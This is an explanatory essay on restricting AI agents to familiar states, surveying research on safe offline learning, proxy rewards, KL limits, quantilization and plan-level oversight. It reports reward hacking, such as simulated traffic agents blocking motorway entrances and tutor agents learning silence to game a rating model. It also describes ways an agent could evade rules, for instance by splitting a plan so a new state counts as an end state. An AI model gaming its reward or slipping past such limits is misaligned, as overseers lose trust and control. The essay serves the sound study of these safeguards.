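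Even if the rule restricts only the intermediate states and lets whoever wants the vaccine choose the end state, it may still block the plan, because the states just before a new artefact are often new as well. Chemists build peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, by attaching one amino acid at a time with the same few reactions. The 20 standard amino acids can form only 400 chains of two, but about 10 trillion chains of ten. On the way to a new chain of ten, a chemist will probably make chains of eight and nine that nobody has made either. A rule that identifies states by their exact molecules would allow the new chain of ten as the end state but forbid the new chain of nine before it.

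Where a plan ends is also partly a matter of choice. The vaccine is the end state for the chemist, but for a health ministry it is an intermediate state on the way to a population that doesn't fall ill, as before the virus appeared. A rule that exempts only end states would let an agent accept the instruction "make a vaccine" but not "protect these people", even if the agent would do the same things in both cases. The agent could also get round the rule by splitting a plan in two, so that an unfamiliar intermediate state became the end state of the first half. The exemption works better if a person grants it for a specific new thing, such as this vaccine, rather than for end states in general.

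The end-state argument is therefore right that a strict rule forbids new artefacts, but it doesn't follow that the middle of the plan can always stay familiar. People's final goals are often ordinary, such as health, food or a warm house. They want new artefacts mainly as a means to these things, so in many valuable plans the unfamiliar state comes in the middle.

### Thirty piles before the big one

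When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. The chain reaction sustains itself if k is at least 1 and dies out if k is lower. In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago was building a pile of graphite and uranium to reach a k of 1, which no pile had done before.

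The group could not have planned this from familiar states alone, because the purpose was to enter a new one. But it first made nearby states familiar. In Fermi's own account, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, the researchers built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. *The Cubical Lattice Concept* gives the same number and says these piles provided information about how to control the reaction and how large the final pile would have to be.

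*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that three of the earlier experiments each tested an arrangement of uranium and graphite that later went into the large pile. From these experiments, the group estimated that k would be 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03 for the three arrangements if each were infinitely large. A real pile has a lower k because it loses neutrons through its surface, so the group had to work out how large a pile made of all three would need to be. They had tested each arrangement, but they still had to estimate how the three would behave together.

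### Known rules and new lemmas

In a proof, each statement, including any *lemma* proved on the way to the main result, follows from axioms, definitions or earlier statements by a fixed rule. A mathematician loses no proofs by using only the accepted rules, because an argument that breaks them isn't a proof. New mathematics would be impossible, though, if mathematicians could use only statements already in the record. In the delivery town, by contrast, the robot gained new routes when it could take new actions between old states.

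A recent proof shows how much familiar rules can produce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, an existing library of checked mathematics, yet the communities say they look forward to explanations of its "new ideas".

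We can better judge whether a proof recombines familiar pieces by checking whether mathematicians already knew its techniques. The rules are too basic for this, just as the alphabet is too basic for judging whether a novel is original.

The early AI results in mathematics mostly avoided unfamiliar states. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems solved in January 2026. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Problem 728 was a minor open problem that known methods could solve. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that nobody had found an earlier solution to it.

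A harder case came in May, when an internal model at OpenAI disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. If neighbouring grid points are one unit apart, a circle of radius 5 around any point passes through 12 others, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size therefore gives every point far enough from the edge 12 others exactly one unit away. Larger grids allow more such neighbours, but the number grows very slowly, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better.

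*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the main ideas of the disproof to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, which he kept fixed while using more and more primes. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians had already used sequences of such systems to build codes and pack spheres, but applying them to this problem was new. Arul Shankar, a co-author, thinks the proof shows that current models can have original ideas.

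Another of the authors, Timothy Gowers, suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts know. Imagine the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits (a different k from the one for neutrons) and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because an expert without the hints could try every string of k bits. Ten bits allow about a thousand strings, and thirty allow about a billion. Gowers guesses that this disproof needs fairly few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample. He suspects that the proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need quite a lot more. On this view, familiarity is a matter of degree, and a plan may use only known techniques and still be very hard to find.

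The novelty of later results is harder to judge. In August Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all do. The previous record was just over five-twelfths. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which this result seemed to provide. But Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, has since given another proof based on two older papers, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years earlier.

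The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also builds on an older one, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, so it is too early to judge how much else in the proof is new.

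All these systems were answering questions that people had already asked. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt whether AI can come up with new conjectures or new fields. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case for an agent kept to familiar states, because a computer storing text is in a familiar physical state however original the ideas are. The agent could therefore make a discovery without bringing about anything strange outside the computer.

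### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

Someone could accept that familiar states allow good plans but argue that few valuable ones remain untried. If all the pieces are available and nobody has to do anything strange, people have probably already tried the best combinations.

One reply is that there are too many combinations to try. With 10,000 familiar actions, there are 10²⁰ possible plans of five steps. If eight billion people each tried one plan every second, they would need about 400 years to try them all. But this figure doesn't prove much, because people don't choose plans at random. Nearly all of those plans are useless, and people can rule them out without testing them.

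It is more informative to look at who would have had to find a particular plan. Thomas Bloom, another author of the unit-distance paper, lists what a mathematician would have needed to find the counterexample:

- to spend a lot of time on the problem;
- to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
- to think it worth extending his grid to other number systems;
- to know enough of a distant part of number theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

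Suppose 10,000 mathematicians are able to do the work. If one in ten meets the first condition, one in twenty meets each of the other three, and the conditions are independent, the expected number who meet all four is 10,000 / (10 × 20³), or about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large profession can miss a plan whose parts are all in its libraries. Melanie Matchett Wood, also a co-author, believes a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had put in the time. But without the AI result, there was no particular reason to assemble such a group.

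Ye's proof supports the same conclusion, if the two older papers could have been combined once both were available. But it came after the AI result, and a combination is easier to find once people know that something similar works. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture, warns that finished proofs often look more obvious than they were.

We also can't tell from successful examples how common such plans are. Liu reports that in a study of 700 Erdős problems listed as open, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four by itself, or about one in 175. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that a wider count of 13 results from this study includes answers that were already in the literature, and that some of the 700 problems may not have been open.

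The argument that good plans have already been found is therefore strongest when a plan is easy to try, many people want the result and the pieces have been available for a long time. For example, a new way to boil an egg is unlikely to make much difference to anyone. The argument is weaker when finding the plan takes a combination of knowledge that few people have. It also has little force when the problem is new, and new diseases and tools keep making old pieces useful in new ways. Nobody could have discovered before 2020 that dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19.

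### Stepping stones that don't look like progress

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have a different reason to doubt that cautious planning leads to great discoveries. They argue that the useful steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), simulated robots searched for a way through a maze in which the direct line to the exit led into a dead end. The program found a solution in 3 of 40 runs when it favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it favoured robots that finished somewhere new, whether or not this was closer to the exit.

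Their later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), applies the idea to inventions. Early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers.

This argument is about whether a step resembles the goal, while a familiarity rule tests whether it resembles the past. Vacuum tubes looked nothing like a computer, but they were familiar to the engineers who built computers with them. An agent kept to familiar states can use such a stepping stone if someone else has already made it. Within the recorded data, stitching even avoids the trap in the maze, because it values a state by where it can lead rather than by how close it is to the exit.

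But value can't pass back through unrecorded states, so the argument is stronger outside the data. The unit-distance problem shows how a useful route can look unpromising. Will Sawin, another of the paper's authors, explains that extending Erdős's grid to any one larger number system gives essentially the same bound as before. Someone who tried a few of these systems would have seen no improvement and no reason to continue. The bound improves only with a whole sequence of growing systems. Tsimerman had thought of this too, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

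Lehman and Stanley's maze was small and enclosed, so a search for new places eventually had to find the exit. When they opened the outer wall so the robots could wander off indefinitely, this search mostly failed as well. Their work gives a reason to let an agent visit some states that don't look useful, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar states in general are worth visiting.

### A few flagged steps

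A compromise is to let the agent plan some unfamiliar steps if it flags them for a person to check first. Arbital describes this as one of two versions of conservative planning. In the other, the agent looks for a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps. Flagging is useful when an unfamiliar step has clear advantages. For example, making a burrito with a nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any ordinary recipe.

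Each approved visit can also add to the set of familiar states. Suppose the delivery robot's owner approves one trip to C, and it goes well. The robot then has eight familiar crossings instead of seven, and the state-constrained rule lets it use 20 one-block moves instead of 16. It can now deliver to the customer at C without approval, and only crossing I still requires it.

The Chicago pile shows how this can work when the new state is dangerous. The group built the pile in layers and measured its activity every night. If a pile has a steady source of neutrons, its total activity is proportional to

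1 / (1 − k),

so activity is 10 times the source at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. As k approaches 1, this number grows without limit, which makes it hard to see in advance where the threshold lies. The researchers therefore plotted a quantity that shrinks as activity grows, namely the square of the pile's effective radius divided by its activity. This quantity falls to zero at the threshold. For example, if it were 30 after 20 layers and 20 after 30 layers, a straight line through those points would reach zero at layer 50. The group could predict where the unfamiliar state began without entering it.

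They needed these measurements because the estimates from the earlier experiments were wrong. The most cautious estimates erred towards making the pile too large, and it reached its critical size at only three-quarters of the height they gave. If the builders had relied on advance approval of the whole design and stopped measuring, they could have passed the threshold without knowing it. Repeated checks protected them much more than a single approval of the plan would have.

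The group could also stop the reaction. Strips of cadmium absorbed neutrons, and any one of them could keep the pile below the threshold. The reaction changed slowly near the threshold. With one strip a centimetre further out than the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. The first run, on 2 December 1942, produced about half a watt. Ten days later the group raised the power to about 200 watts and went no higher, because radiation could have endangered people nearby.

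Few new states offer all these advantages. A doctor can stop giving a new drug but can't take back a dose. Drug developers expand what is familiar in stages by testing on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers and finally thousands of patients, but someone still has to be the first person to receive the drug. If an unfamiliar step can't be undone and there are no warning signs beforehand, whoever checks it has to rely on a prediction.

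### What the checking costs

Checking can take a lot of time and money. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* gives the Chicago pile's estimated cost as $2.7 million in the dollars of the time. The RECOVERY researchers needed 6,425 patients and almost twelve weeks of recruitment to learn whether one familiar drug worked.

An agent can also produce flags faster than people can check them. Suppose it makes 1,000 plans a day, each with 50 steps, and flags 2% of the steps. If each of the resulting 1,000 flags takes fifteen minutes to check, the work would occupy about 31 people for eight hours a day. They might start approving steps without reading them properly, and then the flags would offer little protection.

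Mathematicians have already faced this kind of problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and about half were unverified, according to Liu. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

Automatic checking can greatly reduce this work. Lean's users verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, although the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the proof's 17 million lines are too many for any person to digest. They still had to confirm that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier statement. Most plans in the physical world have no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can write down all the rules that determine whether a plan will turn out well.

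People also have to decide which new states to approve. Suppose one approval makes everything within one unit familiar, and the goal is ten units away. If the checkers know the direction, about ten approvals are enough. If they don't, they may have to cover a region ten units wide in every dimension along which states can differ. That takes about 1,000 approvals with three dimensions and about ten billion with ten. Fermi's group knew the direction because adding layers would bring the pile closer to the threshold. If Lehman and Stanley are right, people often won't know the direction for the most ambitious goals, and a checker who approves only steps that look like progress may reject the ones that matter.

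A series of small approvals can also add up to a large change. For example, if each approved state can raise the dose of a drug by 1% over the last, a hundred approvals can raise it to 2.7 times its original value. To notice this, checkers would have to compare each new state with the original data as well as with the last approved state. The agent also flags only unfamiliar steps, so the checkers may never see a plan that does harm through familiar ones.

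## Is a plan safe because every step is familiar?

A stitching agent joins familiar steps according to their estimated value. If its reward leaves out something people care about, the joined plan can do harm that no recorded trajectory did. The plan still passes a familiarity check, which tests only whether its parts resemble the recorded data. The symmetry argument is that the same recombination produces both useful and harmful new plans, and restricting the agent to familiar states doesn't distinguish between them.

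Suppose an office has shopping records for ten half-years. In each half-year it made one large purchase, such as a printer or a set of chairs, which is all its budget allows. Two of the ten purchases fell in each of the first four months, and one in each of the last two. An agent that can switch between records at the end of any month has a million possible half-years to choose from, as many as with the ten logs and five waypoints.

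| Large purchases in the plan | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| None | 331,776 |
| One, as in every record | 405,504 |
| Two or more, over budget | 262,720 |

Stitching has produced both thrifty and extravagant plans that nobody recorded. If large purchases are more useful and the agent's reward depends only on usefulness, the agent will pick one of the 16 plans with a large purchase every month. The office has made each of these purchases before. Adding the account balance to the state would prevent this, but only if the records contain no overdraft.

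Researchers in safe offline learning therefore set a separate limit on harm. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each step a harm score and caps the average total over a trajectory. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes methods that limit both total harm and distance from the recorded behaviour. These methods need both limits because the recordings include unsafe trajectories, so an agent can stay close to the data and still be unsafe.

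Stitching can also be the only way to find a safe plan. In *CORMA*'s (2026) tests, an agent had to keep within two or three cost limits at once, which it couldn't do by copying any one complete trajectory. A sequence model called CDT-MC earned fairly high rewards on three of the tasks with three limits, but on each of them its worst cost was more than twice the limit. Another method, with a separate component for each limit, broke a limit on seven of twelve tasks. CORMA's own method lowered the average worst cost to 0.97 of the limit, but some tasks may still have exceeded it.

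*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a related result, that checking AI agents separately doesn't establish that they are safe together. For example, if one agent can place orders and another can approve them, neither can spend money alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new. Spera's company has a provisional patent on a checking method, which starts with what the agents can do and adds whatever those abilities make possible, until nothing new appears. The method is quick, but it finds only combinations that somebody has written into the rules.

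### What the restriction does block

The restriction still rules out many harmful plans. It excludes dismantling stars to make painted cars, and any other plan that needs a situation nobody has seen. Arbital adds that a conservative agent might keep using approved kinds of options even after it becomes able to do much more.

A strict rule also prevents a plan from ending in a catastrophe that has never happened, if the description of the state is complete. But it forbids the cooking robot's soup with onions and carrots too. Loosening the rule to allow more useful combinations usually allows more harmful ones.

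Familiar states are also where an agent's predictions and its reward are most reliable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies agents that optimise a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The two were correlated when cars drove much as people do. An agent trained on speed alone made its cars block the motorway entrances, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

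Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't do much damage if it stays close enough to a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward go together. If r is the correlation between the two under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

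This limit applies to how *often* the agent does things, so it can sometimes distinguish plans that a list of familiar states can't. In the office, χ² is about 5.7 for a large purchase every month and 0.2 for none, because large purchases are rare in the records. However, it would also penalise a rare purchase that the office should make more often.

Limiting only an agent's actions can let its state drift gradually. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A limit on states would catch this drift even when every action looks ordinary.

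### Choosing the best of the conservative plans

Arbital gives an unsettling example of a conservative agent. Asked to produce smiles, the agent might avoid making molecular smiley faces but give real people an existing drug such as heroin, because both the drug and its effect are familiar.

Yudkowsky warns that a set of conservative plans may still contain dangerous ones, and that strong optimisation may find them. Suppose one conservative plan in a million is dangerous, and it scores highest because it exploits a flaw in the reward. An agent that picks at random will almost never choose it, but one that finds the highest-scoring plan will choose it every time. The same restriction therefore provides less protection when the agent is more capable.

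He suggests treating a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative plan with the property the agent is looking for. But this could become circular, since every event the AI plans is unusual in that the AI planned it.

Another response is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from the good-enough options. If it picks from the best 1% of the million plans, the chance of picking the dangerous one is one in 10,000. Choosing from a smaller top group seems to improve performance but raise the risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. The agent also has no particular reason to build the same caution into agents it creates.

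*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a bound for this kind of agent when some states report false rewards. For example, suppose 10% of states appear to pay at least 0.9 out of 1, but a tenth of those actually pay nothing. An agent that chooses randomly among the attractive states then earns at least 0.81 on average, while a maximiser may settle in one that pays nothing. The bound weakens if the agent must spend much of its time travelling between good states.

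### Staying close to a model of someone trustworthy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine a similar safeguard in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then train it further for reward while limiting how far it can move from the original predictor. The limit uses *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour would give, on average, that the agent rather than the predictor had chosen it.

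An agent can stay close to a model of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the model gives a press a 1% chance because there is too little data to rule it out. An agent that matches the model exactly, pressing the button 1% of the time, has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be serious for an idealised predictor. The predictor covers every computable explanation of the data, and an explanation written as an n-bit program gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. They assume that the agent's reward is imperfect, so nearly maximal reward is a sign of danger.

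Any program that predicts the trusted people could have a variant that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, then switches to earning nearly maximal reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Past data can't reduce this ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far.

So when the unprecedented event happens, the predictor gives some weight to the switch, and the agent can make it by using about Δ bits of KL divergence once. If Δ is 20, the variant may have only a millionth of the original's weight, but a lifetime limit slightly above 20 bits still lets the agent behave like the variant permanently. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

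To look for this effect in practice, the researchers trained agents based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The reward was another model's rating of how positive a simulated student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the agents learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. They used much of their KL allowance to start this pattern, and continuing it used little more.

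The smaller allowance was 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it picked the original model's over the trained agents' 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can easily redirect a predictor towards a simple pattern, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, the models were weak by today's standards, and the result was bad but not catastrophic.

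They instead propose a more cautious predictor, which keeps all the reasonably plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If three explanations give an action 10%, 4% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those kept, staying close to this predictor is at least as strict as staying close to the trusted person. The agent needs help less often over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute such a predictor.

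The theorem doesn't apply directly to a fixed list of familiar states. The agent can't enter an unlisted state, however much KL divergence it is allowed. The list may also fail to rule out unprecedented events, since driving through familiar crossings in a new order creates an unprecedented history without including a new state.

The problem is likely to return when a learned model classifies states as familiar or unfamiliar. Such a model has to accept some states that were not in its training data, and an optimiser can search for dangerous ones that it wrongly accepts. The cautious remedy could apply here too, with the agent treating a state as familiar only if every plausible model of the data classified it as familiar.

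*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the caution in the reward instead, by training a language model on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of human preferences. The model won 40.8% of comparisons without a KL limit and 36.0% with one, although without the limit it moved about ten times as far from the original model. Staying close to familiar behaviour may therefore be unnecessary if the reward is cautious enough, but it is difficult to know whether it is.

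### Does the restriction remove more harm than benefit?

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the true reward, which the agents never saw, so their experiments partly answer this question. The table shows median results with the χ² penalty (higher is better).

| Simulation | No limit | Base policy | Limit on actions | Limit on states | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
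| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.3 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 8.5 |

The limit on states prevented the collapse in all four simulations and beat the limit on actions in three. But it achieved only about 7% of the improvement that training on the true reward made over the base policy in traffic, 16% in the pandemic and 61% for blood glucose. In the tomato world it did better than training on the true reward. These figures are a best case for every kind of limit, because they use the strength that worked best, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't be sure of choosing that strength.

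Sometimes no penalty strength makes the agent choose the better policy. Suppose a familiar policy earns 10 points on a flawed reward, a truly better one earns 14 and a harmful one earns 20. The agent loses λ points for each unit of distance from the familiar policy, and the better policy is 4 units away, so it beats the familiar policy only if λ is below 1. If the harmful policy is 12 units away, any λ above 0.75 ranks it below the better one, so 0.9 works. But if the harmful policy is only 6 units away, λ would have to be above 3 to do this, so no setting selects the better policy.

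In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a workable λ in four small grid worlds, using two measures of distance and two ways of making the policies partly random. They did ten training runs for each of the 16 combinations. In nine combinations, no λ worked in any run. They found a workable λ in 40% to 100% of runs in one world, but never in another. They were testing a rival to their own method, and their test was stricter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues because the limit had to favour the best policy, not merely an improvement.

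Both studies penalise distance from a familiar policy rather than forbidding unfamiliar states. A direct test would run the same stitching agent with and without the restriction, on tasks where researchers know the true value of each outcome. Some tasks would have to allow harmful plans made entirely of familiar states, or the restriction would look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 unrestricted plans include 10 harmful and 100 valuable ones, while 1,000 restricted plans include 2 harmful and 40 valuable ones. The restriction prevents 8 harmful plans and loses 60 valuable ones, so it is worth having if the average harm prevented is more than 7.5 times the average benefit lost.

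People have refunds, fire brigades and courts for familiar harms, but may have no remedy for an unprecedented one. This favours keeping an agent to familiar states, even if the restriction blocks only a minority of harmful plans. The advantage shrinks if the agent can repeat a familiar harm faster than people can remedy it.

### Judging steps, plans and results

A household robot might turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe given the kitchen's initial state, but together they could cause a fire. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of plans like this, each with a safe and an unsafe version, and tested whether a small model could tell them apart. The model judged either each step separately or the whole plan at once. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores.

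| What the model judged | Unsafe plans it caught | Safe plans it wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 30 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 56% |
| The whole plan | 44 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 67% |

Judging the whole plan caught many more dangers, but the model still rejected over half of the safe plans. It was right 87% of the time on a broader test of nearly 2,000 plans, so dangers that arise only from combining steps seem especially hard to judge. The comparison is also unfair to stepwise judging, because the model received only the original state of the kitchen at every step. With the predicted state after the earlier steps, it could have accounted for the burner being on when the napkins arrived.

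Limiting an agent to familiar states can rule out some harmful plans that a limit on steps would allow. Setting down napkins and lighting a burner are both routine actions, but if nobody has recorded napkins beside a lit burner, that state is unfamiliar. Harms that involve only familiar states need a different check.

| Plan | Are the steps familiar? | Are the states familiar? | A check that could catch it |
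|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle stars to make painted cars | no | no | familiarity of steps or states |
| Put napkins beside a lit burner | yes | no, if the state includes both | familiarity of states |
| Make a large purchase every month | yes | yes, if the state omits the balance | total cost |
| Produce smiles with heroin | yes | yes | judgement of the result |

People can easily check totals when they know what to add up. But a limit on the *average* total can still allow a rare disaster. A limit that every state must satisfy avoids this, provided the state includes the running total.

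For other harms, someone has to predict the result and judge it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel and a cab, which could put a traveller at risk if the hotel is in an unsafe area and the cab arrives late at night. Spotting this requires knowledge of the area and the time, which a comparison with earlier bookings might not provide. The results of long plans are also harder to predict, and a judge that relies on the agent's predictions will share its mistakes.

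*MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an overseer scores each step by how much it seems to improve future prospects. The agent is rewarded based on that score and the step's immediate reward, but not on what happens later. It therefore has no incentive to learn a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. In the office, an overseer who remembers the first large purchase can mark down the second. But like any checker who approves only visible progress, the overseer may also mark down the early steps of a valuable plan.
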